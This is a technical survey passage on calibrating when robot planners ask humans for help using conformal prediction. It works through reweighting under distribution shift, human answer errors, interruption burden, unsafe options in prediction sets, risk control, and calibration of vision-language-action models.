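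No method can guarantee coverage in every new setting, as *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out. Each remedy therefore needs some information about how the new setting differs from the old one.

### What the remedies need to know

Reweighting makes the calibration set resemble the new setting. Suppose a quarter of the calibration scenarios involve the stove, but half of the requests in the new home do. Each stove scenario gets a weight of 0.50/0.25 = 2, and every other scenario gets 0.50/0.75 = 0.67. The builder sorts the nonconformity scores as before, then picks the score at which the running total of the weights, rather than the number of scenarios, reaches the required share.

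These weights are likelihood ratios, which measure how much more common a kind of scenario is in the new setting. Computing them requires knowing both distributions or having an extra sample from the new setting, according to *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025). A robot can collect such a sample by recording scenes and instructions as it works, and nobody has to label it. But reweighting assumes that the same scene and instruction still call for the same action. If the new owner says "soda" and means sparkling water, only new labels will help. Reweighting also can't make up for a kind of scenario that is missing from the calibration set.

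A different approach is to accept some loss of coverage and calculate how large it could be. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives a bound that *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) later extended from coverage to other kinds of error:

coverage ≥ 1 − ε − Σ w̃ᵢ dᵢ, where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (1 + Σ wⱼ)

Here wᵢ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the builder gives calibration scenario i in advance. The number dᵢ measures how much the data's distribution would change if scenario i swapped places with the new one. It is a total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between the two distributions. For exchangeable data, every dᵢ is 0 and the guarantee is not weakened.

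Suppose 200 of the 400 calibration scenarios are a year old, with a distance of 0.20, and 200 are recent, with a distance of 0.02. With equal weights, coverage could fall by 11.0 points. If the old scenarios get a weight of 0.1 and the recent ones keep a weight of 1, it could fall by 3.6 points. But the threshold would then depend mostly on the 200 recent scenarios, so it would vary more by chance.

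The builder doesn't know these distances and can't practically estimate them without knowing the two distributions. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* proposes estimating the lost coverage from unlabelled data instead. Even without estimates, the bound is a reason to give recent scenarios more weight.

Online adjustment uses the answers the robot gets, so it needs no description of the new setting. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) starts from a score that estimates how likely help is to improve the result. The agent asks for help whenever this score reaches a threshold. Below the threshold, it still asks with a small probability, because otherwise it could not detect cases where it had needed help.

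Suppose the threshold is 0.60, the user accepts missing 10% of the cases where help was needed, the robot asks at random in 5% of the cases below the threshold, and the step size is 0.01. The threshold then moves as follows:

- If a random question shows that the robot needed help, the threshold falls by 0.01 × (1/0.05) × (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.17, to 0.43.
- If the robot asked because of a high score and needed the help, the threshold rises by 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001.
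- If the help made no difference, or the robot didn't ask, the threshold stays where it is.

The drop is large because each useful random question stands for 19 similar cases that the robot didn't check.

This method limits the share of needed help that the robot misses over a long run, without assuming that the data come from one source. The limit differs from a success rate because it covers only the decisions that help would improve. If those are 40% of all decisions and the robot misses a tenth of them, it goes without useful help on 4% of all decisions. On simulated household plans, the method asked for help far less often than a language model that decided for itself when to ask, and its rate of missed help was comparable or lower. Its main weakness is that the threshold falls only after there is evidence of missed help, so errors can cluster just after a sudden change.

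### Averages that hide groups

Suppose two thirds of a robot's instructions are clear and one third are ambiguous. If the robot succeeds with 95% of the clear ones and 65% of the ambiguous ones, its overall success rate is (2 × 95 + 65)/3 = 85%, which meets a target of 85%. But a user who tends to give ambiguous instructions will see it fail about one time in three. In another home where the proportions are reversed, the overall rate drops to (95 + 2 × 65)/3 = 75%, although the robot is no worse at either kind of instruction.

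*Introspective Planning* reports KnowNo's results separately for 200 clear and 200 ambiguous instructions. With GPT-3.5, KnowNo succeeded on 90.5% of the clear instructions and 84.5% of the ambiguous ones. With GPT-4, it succeeded on 95.0% and 93.5%. These gaps are much smaller than in the example, but they may not apply to the main test, which mixes the two kinds of instruction. KnowNo scored 83.0% on that test with each model, which is lower than its score on either separate set, though a mix of equally difficult instructions should score between the two. With GPT-4 the difference is too large to be chance, so the separate sets must have been easier than the mixed one.

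The direct remedy is a separate threshold for each group, as described earlier. If 267 of 400 calibration scenarios are clear and 133 are ambiguous, a builder who wants to promise 85% coverage for a group with 99% confidence uses the 241st score for the clear group and the 123rd for the ambiguous group. Average coverage is then 89.9% and 91.8%, compared with 89.0% for a single threshold. Using two groups therefore raises the required coverage only slightly, whereas the seven groups in the earlier example each had to be calibrated at about 95%. Separate thresholds could also reduce needless questions, because the clear group's threshold would normally rise. The ambiguous group's threshold would normally fall, making its lists longer.

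Telling these two groups apart is harder, because the robot was already bad at recognising ambiguous instructions. More practical groups are based on things the robot can observe, such as the room, the user, or whether there is an oven in the scene.

Wang and colleagues use a classifier to estimate which group an instruction belongs to. Suppose it gives an instruction a 70% chance of being ambiguous. A threshold that covers 95% of clear and 65% of ambiguous calibration scenarios would give a weighted coverage of 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 65 = 74%, below the 85% target. The system lowers the threshold until the weighted coverage reaches the target, for example at 98% and 80%. If the classifier's probabilities are correct, overall coverage holds for any mixture of the known groups, but coverage for ambiguous instructions may still be below average.

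When no groups have been defined, the methods weight each calibration example by its similarity to the new input and drop the least similar ones. They were tested on images and on questions to language models, not on robots. A planner that already compares instructions to retrieve stored cases could try this approach with few changes.

### When people answer wrongly

Ren and colleagues assume that the person always helps faithfully, and they leave human error to future work. Its effect is easy to bound. If the robot asks once in a share h of scenarios and people answer wrongly with probability e, then:

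plan success ≥ coverage − h × e

KnowNo's kitchen robot asked for help in 67% of scenarios. At 85% coverage, if people answered wrongly 5% of the time, plan success could fall by up to 3.4 points, to 81.6%. The loss is larger for plans with several steps. In the toy-food test, the robot asked at 58% of steps, or about 1.7 times in a trial with three items. If each answer had a 5% chance of being wrong and one wrong answer made the trial fail, the measured plan success of 76% would have fallen to about 70%.

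A higher target may not help when people sometimes answer wrongly, because it also leads to more questions. When CoFineLLM's target rose from 85% to 96%, success rose from 97.0% to 99.0%, while the share of missions with a question rose from 7.8% to 61.7%. Suppose again that 5% of answers are wrong and that each wrong answer ruins the mission. If each of those missions had one question, success would be about 96.6% at the lower target and 96.0% at the higher one.

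How often people choose wrongly from a prediction set depends on what they need to know. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with 450 people, who named objects in briefly shown photographs, identified emotions in online comments, or classified names in sentences. Some people got no help, some got the model's three most likely answers, and some got conformal sets of varying size. On all three tasks, people given conformal sets were more accurate than those given three answers.

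But people's accuracy could be far below the coverage of the sets. On the emotion task, the sets contained the right answer 91.8% of the time, and people chose it 59.1% of the time. They picked an answer from the set in 92% of cases, but often picked the wrong one. With a procedure that made the sets slightly larger, averaging 2.77 options instead of 2.49, accuracy fell to 56.9%. The model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time, so on this task people with the sets did worse than the model alone.

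A robot's user usually knows what they want, such as the Coke, whereas a reader can only guess what a stranger felt when writing a comment. The trial is more relevant when the user has to judge a fact, such as whether a ceramic bowl is safe in the microwave. It is also relevant because KnowNo users are asked to choose the highest-ranked acceptable option, which is easy to get wrong. Hullman, Wu and colleagues argue more generally in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) that it is unclear how a coverage guarantee relates to people's goals and the ways they use a prediction set.

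Builders can include human error in the calculation. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) describes each expert by a confusion matrix, a table of how often the expert gives each answer for each correct answer. Suppose people who should choose the stainless-steel bowl pick it 90% of the time, the other metal bowl 8% of the time and the plastic bowl 2% of the time. If the set omits the other metal bowl and people choose between the remaining two in the same proportions as before, they choose correctly 90/92, or 98%, of the time. A builder could use such a table to estimate plan success at each threshold. Cresswell and colleagues describe an earlier proposal by Straitouri and colleagues to choose the error rate that makes the expert most accurate. The first tests of that proposal used simulated experts.

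People can also make the outcome worse when the prediction set omits the right action. KnowNo relies on the person to halt the robot in that case, but someone in a hurry may pick the closest option, and the robot then does the wrong thing instead of stopping. The success rate doesn't change, because a set without the right action already counts as a failure under the guarantee.

### The burden of frequent questions

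Questions take attention even when people answer them correctly. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) describes an experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which people worked more slowly, made more errors, and felt more discomfort and anxiety when a computer interrupted them in the middle of a task rather than at a natural break. In *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), people found a robot that asked them questions helpful and only slightly distracting, but not very comfortable to work with. A robot that could finish another part of its job first might therefore do better to wait to ask until the person pauses.

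Providing labels is also tiring for users. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots for people with paralysis, participants had to make 153 comparisons to express their full preferences. They completed only about 41 before the 30-minute limit, and the process caused severe fatigue. At that pace, 400 answers would take nearly five hours. Labelling a scenario may be quicker than comparing options, but fatigue could still be a problem for the plan to have users supply a home robot's calibration set.

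Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024), in *To Ask or Not To Ask*, designed a robot that accounts for the user's workload when deciding whether to ask for help. The robot picks up food for people who can't feed themselves, and it can ask which way to use the fork. The researchers had 106 people, 14 of them with mobility limitations, answer a robot's questions while doing other tasks and rate the workload. They used these ratings to train a model that predicts the workload of another question from the type and timing of recent ones. The robot asks only if its uncertainty about the best action outweighs the predicted workload.

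In a study with 19 users, the robot's task success was 26% higher than with a version that never asked for help, and users' workload rose 47% less than with a version that always asked. But this rule has no target success rate, and the robot may give up success to reduce the user's workload. In simulation, with workload predictions based on people without limitations, it asked for help with 87% of foods and had an average task reward of 0.67. With predictions based on people with mobility limitations and therapists simulating such limitations, it asked for help with 33% of foods and the reward fell to 0.34. The one participant with a severe limitation in the real study reported a low workload under every version, perhaps because asking for and discussing help was already part of their daily life. Adjusting the rule for each user seems better than assuming that everyone in a group wants fewer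 questions.

### Dangerous options in the question

The coverage guarantee concerns only whether the set contains the correct action. If the plastic bowl is the correct choice, a set that also includes the metal bowl still satisfies the guarantee.

*Introspective Planning* tested this with GPT-4 on scenarios that all involved a hazard. In some, considering safety resolved an ambiguous instruction, such as when the robot had to choose between a metal and a plastic bowl for the microwave. In others, several safe choices remained, or the instruction itself was dangerous. The last column gives the share of prediction sets that contained at least one unsafe option.

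| Planner | Success | Help rate | Exact set | Unsafe option in set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo (target 85%) | 83% | 78% | 22% | 64% |
| Prompt Set | 55% | 43% | 54% | 31% |
| Introspective, direct | 93% | 72% | 90% | 6% |

KnowNo came close to its target and did far better than the uncalibrated Prompt Set, seemingly in large part because it kept unsafe options alongside the right ones. Since 22% of its sets didn't lead to a question, the robot offered a person an unsafe option in at least 42% of all scenarios.

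A careful person would decline the unsafe option. If people answered wrongly 5% of the time and chose the unsafe option in half of those cases, about one scenario in a hundred would end in a dangerous action that a person had approved. The assumption of a perfect helper is also weakest when the instruction itself is dangerous, because someone who has just asked for a metal bowl in the microwave will probably choose it again from a list.

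The planners less often chose a dangerous action without asking for help. In the broader Safe Mobile Manipulation test with GPT-4, KnowNo was certain of an unsafe action in 1.0% of scenarios and the calibrated introspective planner in 1.5%. That is 2 and 3 scenarios out of 200, too few to rank the planners. The coverage guarantee doesn't limit this rate either, so the 15% of failures it allows could all be dangerous.

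### Weighting errors by harm

Conformal risk control replaces the yes-or-no test of coverage with a loss, a number that measures how bad the outcome is. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows how to keep the average loss below a chosen limit α. The loss must never rise as the set grows. If B is the largest possible loss, the builder picks the highest threshold at which:

(sum of the N calibration losses + B) / (N + 1) ≤ α

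If the loss is 1 when the correct action is missing and 0 otherwise, this is ordinary conformal prediction. With 400 scenarios and a limit of 0.15, it allows 59 misses, which gives the same 341st score as before.

Suppose the builder assigns a miss a loss of 1 if the scenario involves heat or blades and 0.1 otherwise, and sets the limit at 0.05. The losses can then total at most 401 × 0.05 − 1 = 19.05.

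| Threshold | Misses with a hazard | Other misses | Sum of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 16 | 60 | 22.0 |
| 0.25 | 13 | 50 | 18.0 |
| 0.20 | 10 | 41 | 14.1 |

The builder chooses weights such as 0.25 by judging how many spoiled errands are as bad as one hazardous miss, which can't be determined statistically. The limit of 0.05 still applies to an average, so it would also permit misses in 5% of scenarios if every miss were hazardous.

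A builder can target the worst outcome more directly by counting only scenarios in which the robot would take a dangerous action without asking. The builder sets the loss to 1 in those scenarios and 0 in all others, and treats an empty set as if it contained the model's first choice. Lowering the threshold only adds options, so if the robot asks in a scenario at one threshold, it also asks at every lower one. The loss therefore never rises as the sets grow, as the method requires. With 400 scenarios and a limit of 1%, the builder lowers the threshold until the robot takes a dangerous action without asking in at most 3 of them. A limit of 0.1% would require at least 999 scenarios.

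The same method can't easily keep dangerous options out of the question the robot asks. A larger set of options is more likely to contain the right action but also more likely to contain a dangerous one, so a loss that penalises both missing the right action and offering a dangerous one can rise or fall as the set grows. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that the guarantee can then fail, with an average loss close to the maximum. Human error causes the same problem, because people choose less accurately from longer lists.

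*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares two repairs. One replaces the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any lower one. If including an unsafe option in the set gives a loss of 0.5, the replacement loss is at least 0.5 in every scenario where the model has listed one, because the largest set always includes it. If such scenarios are common, there may be no threshold that meets the limit. The other repair smooths the average loss instead of each scenario's loss, but its guarantee holds only as the calibration set becomes very large. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) bases the guarantee on stability, which roughly means that adding or removing one scenario barely affects the loss at the chosen setting. Builders would have to show that this holds for their own planner.

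Removing dangerous options first and calibrating the set afterwards is simpler. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, show how to put a guarantee on a safety warning. People watch a robot, a small drone in this study, and stop it when its behaviour looks unsafe. The system then computes how close a new state must be to the states they flagged to trigger an alarm. Because the calibration uses only unsafe states, the guarantee limits the share of unsafe states that the system misses, however rare they are. The method can work with about 25 unsafe examples, but the guarantee doesn't limit false alarms.

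A planner could use the same idea to filter out dangerous options. Suppose people mark one dangerous option in each of 99 scenarios, and a model gives every option a danger score. If the robot removes every option that scores at least as high as the 95th highest of the 99 marked options' scores, it will remove 95% of similar dangerous options on average. In a test like the one above, the share of sets with an unsafe option might fall from 64% to about 3%, if each set had only one and the filter worked equally well on options that the planner rates highly. The filter may work less well on those options, since a model that wrongly rates putting metal in a microwave as a good option could make the same mistake when it scores danger.

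The filter will also remove some safe options, including correct ones, so the builder has to run it on the calibration scenarios before computing the threshold, as with LAP's feasibility check. If the filter rejects too many correct actions, the builder has to accept a weaker one or find a better danger score.

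## Errors in seeing and in carrying out the action

A robot that picks the right option from its list can still fail. The scene description used to generate the list may name the wrong objects, or the arm may drop what it picks up. KnowNo's guarantee covers neither error, because the proof assumes that the description is correct and that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses. Ren and colleagues call these assumptions the method's primary limitation.

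### From a correct plan to a finished task

Suppose a robot chooses the right action in 87% of scenarios and successfully carries out 90% of those actions. Its task success is 0.87 × 0.90 = 78.3%, below a target of 85%. To finish 85% of tasks, it would have to choose correctly in 0.85/0.90 = 94.4% of scenarios. The builder can set 94.4% as the target, and the robot will ask more questions. But if the robot carries out only 84% of its correct choices, no target is high enough, because even perfect choices would leave task success at 84%. Long tasks are harder to complete because each step can fail. If the robot has to move three items and succeeds with each 90% of the time, it completes 0.9³ = 73% of its correct plans.

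The builder also has to estimate the 90% from physical trials. If the robot succeeds in 90 of 100 trials, its true rate could plausibly be from 82% to 95%, and at 82% it could not meet the 85% goal. KnowNo's kitchen robot had a plan success of 87% and a task success of 76%, so it carried out about 87% of its correct choices, and asking more questions would not have raised that rate.

### Wrong objects in the text

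In the toy-food test, the object detector often confused dark items such as peanut butter and the meat patty. Ren and colleagues therefore changed the scenarios so that such items never appeared together. The simulated person liked peanut butter, which the prompt mentioned, and disliked the meat patty. If the detector had labeled the patty as peanut butter, the language model would probably have given the blue plate a high score, and the robot would have put the patty there without asking.

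Leaving out these pairs is reasonable in a test of the planner, but the guarantee then applies only to the remaining scenes, not to a kitchen where someone might put both items on the table. For some of the harder kitchen tasks, including putting the plastic bowl in the microwave, the researchers also supplied the object locations and scripted the movements.

In the LAP trial described earlier, the vision model LLaVA listed objects that weren't there in 4 of 20 scenes, so the true rate could be from about 6% to 44%. Mullen and Manocha tested only 20 scenes because someone had to check each list and the resulting options by hand. They also name perception as the main limitation of their method.

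A missed object can be more dangerous than a falsely detected one. A falsely detected cup leads to a needless question or a fruitless search. But if the list of objects omits the plastic bowl, the metal bowl is the only bowl listed, and the robot may put it in the microwave without asking.

A builder can include such errors in the calibration by running the detector on real scenes and having people label the correct action from the scene itself, not from the list. When the detector misses the plastic bowl, the correct label is usually "an option not listed here", which would tend to score low. Enough of these cases would lower the threshold and make the robot ask more often. But someone has to arrange 400 physical scenes, whereas a computer can generate 400 text descriptions in moments.

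### Calibrating whole routes from camera images

Navigation researchers already have large collections of real scenes. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) calibrates models that follow written directions through panoramic photographs of buildings. At each point, the model can move to a neighbouring viewpoint or stop. It chooses directly from the images, so its errors in seeing affect its scores and the threshold.

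The unit of calibration is an episode, meaning one complete route. As in KnowNo's version for longer plans, the worst step determines the score of the whole sequence. In the simplest version of ENCP, each step's score is:

(1 − p) / (2 − p_max)

Here p is the model's confidence in the correct move and p_max is its highest confidence in any move. Dividing by 2 − p_max lets more options into the set when the model is unsure. Suppose calibration gives a limit of 0.60. When p_max is 0.90, a move needs a confidence of at least 1 − 0.60 × 1.10 = 0.34 to enter the set. When p_max is 0.40, it needs only 1 − 0.60 × 1.60 = 0.04.

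The researchers compared this with the ordinary method of pooling all steps as if they were separate examples. They calibrated in buildings the models had seen in training and tested in new ones. The table gives the results for one model, DUET, on the Room-to-Room collection. Coverage here is the average share of steps at which the set contained the correct move.

| Target | Coverage, pooled steps | Average set size | Coverage, ENCP | Average set size |
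|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.4% | 2.6 | 96.5% | 6.7 |
| 80% | 72.9% | 1.4 | 93.6% | 6.1 |
| 70% | 60.8% | 1.0 | 89.7% | 5.2 |

ENCP met every target in the table, but with much larger sets. Coverage by step is also an easy test for a method designed to cover whole routes, since a route with one miss in six steps has 83% coverage by step but counts as a failure by route. Measured by route, only one of six combinations of model and collection reached its target in the new buildings. Within a single pool of buildings, average route coverage matched the target almost exactly, as it nearly always does with random splits, so the shortfall comes from the change of building. Calibrating in buildings left out of the model's training would probably remove much of the shortfall.

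The operator decides when the robot should ask for help by setting a limit on the size of the prediction set. Feliren and colleagues simulated this with a helper that always knew the correct move. They don't specify whether the ask rates are the share of steps or the share of routes on which the robot asked for help.

| DUET asks when the set has | Ask rate | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| (never asks) | 0% | 71.2% |
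| more than 15 moves | 6.4% | 76.9% |
| more than 8 moves | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| more than 1 move | 68.7% | 98.8% |

The coverage guarantee doesn't apply to these assisted routes, because help changes where the robot goes and what it sees next. The researchers tried the size limits on the test routes, so an operator would have to use other data to choose a limit. The simulated robot moves between fixed viewpoints without slipping or getting stuck, so ENCP accounts for errors in seeing but not in moving.

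### Checking the predicted result of a movement

Yuan and colleagues address movement errors with the system described earlier, in which a vision-language model scores descriptions of what the robot's proposed movements would do. They calibrate this model together with the control policy that proposes the movements. Each calibration example is a whole task with two or three checks, such as one before grasping a cup and one before placing it, and the worst check determines the example's score.

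The robot's response depends on what is in the prediction set:

- If the set contains one movement, the robot carries it out and continues to the next check.
- If it contains several options, the robot asks a question in words. A model rewrites the instruction to include the answer, and the system checks again.
- If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take over and correct its movement. These corrections train a small extra model that adjusts the policy's later movements.

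In KnowNo, when none of the listed actions is correct, a person names another one. Here, naming the action wouldn't help, because the arm can't yet do it.

Yuan and colleagues also compute the nonconformity score differently from KnowNo when several options are right. If the instruction is "move the cup to a bin" and two bins are acceptable, with scores of 0.55 and 0.35, KnowNo would calibrate on 0.55, while Yuan and colleagues use 0.35. Their guarantee therefore covers every acceptable option, so the robot tends to ask which bin the person prefers. This avoids guessing at an unstated preference but adds a question for people who don't mind which bin is used.

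They calibrated on 80 examples, half of them ambiguous, with a target of 85%. For the cup task, they ran 40 trials with a real robot arm, half of them ambiguous. The comparison system, Forewarn, uses the same kind of checking model without calibration. In the table, a trial that succeeded after a clarifying question counts as a success.

| Outcome in 40 trials | Forewarn | Calibrated, before learning | Calibrated, after learning |
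|---|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 26 | 30 | 34 |
| Rightly asked for help | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Asked needlessly | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Acted wrongly | 10 | 3 | 6 |

Calibration reduced the number of wrong actions from 10 to 3. Learning from corrections then brought task success to 85%, but wrong actions rose to 6 because the robot no longer asked for help in any trial it failed to complete. Under the guarantee, a justified request for help counts as correct, and by that standard the system did slightly worse after learning, with 34 correct responses instead of 36. With only 40 trials, that difference could easily be due to chance. Still, anyone using this method should track wrong actions as well as successes after each round of learning.

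The system needed less physical help than the two alternatives. In the cup task, people corrected the arm during 6% of the steps in an average trial, compared with 10% when a person watched and took over at will, and 16% when the robot asked whenever several copies of its policy disagreed. In a harder task, fitting a table leg into a hole, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%. The researchers counted each clarifying question as one step, so a robot could ask quite a few without raising its percentage much.

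The guarantee assumes that the predicted results come true and that the descriptions are accurate. If the simulator predicts that the leg will slide into the hole and it jams instead, the robot fails even though its choice counts as correct under the guarantee. Yuan and colleagues had slightly less success with the table leg and with a simulated nut on a peg, which they attribute to the difficulty of predicting precise contact in simulation.

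### Models that produce movements directly

A vision-language-action model takes camera images, an instruction and the robot's current position, and outputs movement commands without first writing a plan. π₀-FAST, for example, generates these commands as tokens, as a language model generates text. At each step it produces a short series of movements, and the number of tokens used to encode the series varies.

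Such a model has no short list of options to show a person. No single token stands for "pick up the carrot", and few people could choose between two strings of joint angles. A low probability for one movement isn't necessarily a warning, because there may be several good ways to grasp the same cup. Errors tend to build up gradually, as when the gripper drifts away from an object. For these reasons, help usually means that someone else supplies the next movement. Yuan and colleagues' method could restore a list of options by describing predicted results, but it requires a reliable simulator.

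In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) instead trained a small model to predict when π₀-FAST needs help. For each token π₀-FAST generates, the small model receives four measures of uncertainty, including the token's probability and how widely π₀-FAST spread its probability over the alternatives. It reads these measures in order and outputs the probability that the robot needs help at that step. In one version, an expert marked every training step where the movement didn't advance the task. Another version required less labeling work because the labels recorded only whether the whole attempt succeeded.

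The researchers compared this predictor with conformal baselines that reduce each step to one number and ask for help when that number exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that the baselines would miss at most 20% of the steps that need help. The familiar data came from 160 attempts at four tasks in a toy kitchen, and the shifted data from 469 attempts with objects that were in new positions or that the robot hadn't seen before. Both methods in the table used the expert's labels for each step.

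| Method | Needed help caught, familiar | Requests justified, familiar | Needed help caught, shifted | Requests justified, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSIGHT | 78.4% | 80.0% | 42.7% | 72.8% |
| Conformal threshold | 81.8% | 32.3% | 74.8% | 45.1% |

On familiar data, the conformal threshold stayed within its limit on missed steps by asking for help at about 69% of steps. Judging from the published rates, about 27% of steps needed help, so random requests would have been justified 27% of the time, only slightly below the conformal method's 32%. The method asks so often because its score, a single number per step, hardly separates good movements from bad ones, and calibration can compensate only by triggering more requests. INSIGHT caught nearly as many of the steps that needed help with far fewer false alarms, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on how many it misses.

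On shifted data, where the scenes change, INSIGHT missed more than half of the steps that needed help. The conformal threshold missed about a quarter, which is still over its 20% limit. Karli and colleagues conclude that INSIGHT is generally the more balanced method, and on familiar data it clearly is. On shifted data, a user who worries most about missed failures might prefer the conformal threshold, despite its many interruptions.

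INSIGHT asked for help much less often when it was trained only on outcome labels, which are easier to collect. On familiar data, this version asked for help on only 18.5% of the steps that needed it, although 85% of its requests were justified.

A builder could combine learning with calibration by using new labelled attempts to set a threshold on INSIGHT's output score. The threshold would limit the share of steps where the robot needs help but doesn't ask for it. Each attempt would have to count as one example, because its steps depend on each other. Even then, the limit would apply to missed requests for help, not to failed tasks.

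### Calibrating on complete attempts

*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned predictor with a guarantee on task success. The robot retrieves four recorded demonstrations similar to its current situation and uses them as examples. A small added model estimates how far the robot's next movement is from the one an expert would make. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the expert supplies the movement.

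They choose the threshold by running the robot, in four steps:

1. Fix ten candidate thresholds.
2. For each candidate, let the robot attempt every calibration task from start to finish, with help whenever it asks, and count the failures.
3. Compute how likely so few failures would be if the true failure rate were exactly at the user's limit. Keep the candidate only if this probability is at most 0.05/10 = 0.005.
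4. Of the candidates that remain, use the one with which the robot asked least.

Dividing 0.05 by the number of candidate thresholds keeps the chance of accepting any bad one below 5%. With ten candidates, the cutoff for each is 0.005. Suppose the limit is a 10% failure rate and the robot completes 50 attempts without failing. If its true failure rate were 10%, the probability of this would be 0.9⁵⁰ = 0.0052, which is slightly above the cutoff, so the candidate is not accepted. It would be accepted after 51 attempts without a failure.

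Each candidate threshold needs its own test because changing the threshold changes where the robot goes next, so failures and requests for help don't necessarily rise or fall steadily as the threshold changes. The advantage over KnowNo is that every failed attempt counts, whatever the cause, including a misidentified bowl, a dropped bowl or bad help from the expert.

Liu and colleagues tested three vision-language-action models on four groups of simulated tasks. The table shows averages over the four groups, and the ask rate is the share of decisions at which the robot asked for help. In the random-request comparison, the robot asked equally often but at random moments.

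| Model | Success without help | Success with calibrated requests | Ask rate | Success with random requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA | 51.8% | 62.8% | 20.8% | 54.9% |
| π₀-FAST | 62.8% | 72.0% | 49.0% | 65.5% |
| OpenVLA | 57.4% | 68.6% | 33.3% | 60.3% |

The timing of requests matters, since requests made at random times gave only about a quarter to a third of the improvement. The robots met their target success rates in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task group. In the exception, π₀-FAST succeeded 78.9% of the time against a target of 80%. The researchers attribute this to the limited number of test attempts, and with about 1,000 attempts, a miss of 1.1 points could easily be chance.

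A calibrated robot should usually have done better than its target. The researchers reserved 200 starting situations per task group for calibration. If the robot made one attempt from each, a candidate threshold for an 80% target could pass with at most 25 failures, a success rate of at least 87.5%. In the tests, the three π₀-FAST groups with that target had success rates of 78.9%, 83.1% and 83.2%. A threshold with a true success rate of 83.2% would pass calibration only about 6% of the time. Choosing the candidate with the fewest requests for help favours those that passed by luck, which may explain part of the gap, but the calibration attempts may also have been easier than the test attempts.

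The targets for the group of long tasks were modest, at 35% to 40%. On those tasks, the expert made 66% of π₀-FAST's decisions, yet success rose only from 34.2% to 42.7%. The expert was another trained model, not a person, and asking it for help more often can't correct its mistakes. If no candidate passes the test, the builder needs a better robot or a better helper.

The expert's corrections are also added to the stored demonstrations. Over several rounds with π₀-FAST, success rose and the robot asked less often. Each update changes the robot's behaviour, so the researchers recalibrate with new attempts every time and divide the 5% risk among the rounds. With five rounds, each round is allowed 1%, and a candidate must pass at 0.001 instead of 0.005.

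This takes little effort in simulation. On a physical robot, ten candidates with 200 attempts each would take 2,000 attempts, or about 33 hours at one minute per attempt, and someone would have to reset the scene each time and be ready to help. Collecting KnowNo's 400 single-step labels takes an hour and a half and requires no robot. A builder could reduce the work by testing only two or three candidates, which also makes the test easier to pass. Alternatively, the builder could calibrate the choice of action from labels, as KnowNo does, and then run one batch of complete attempts to check that the finished robot succeeds as often as the user needs.
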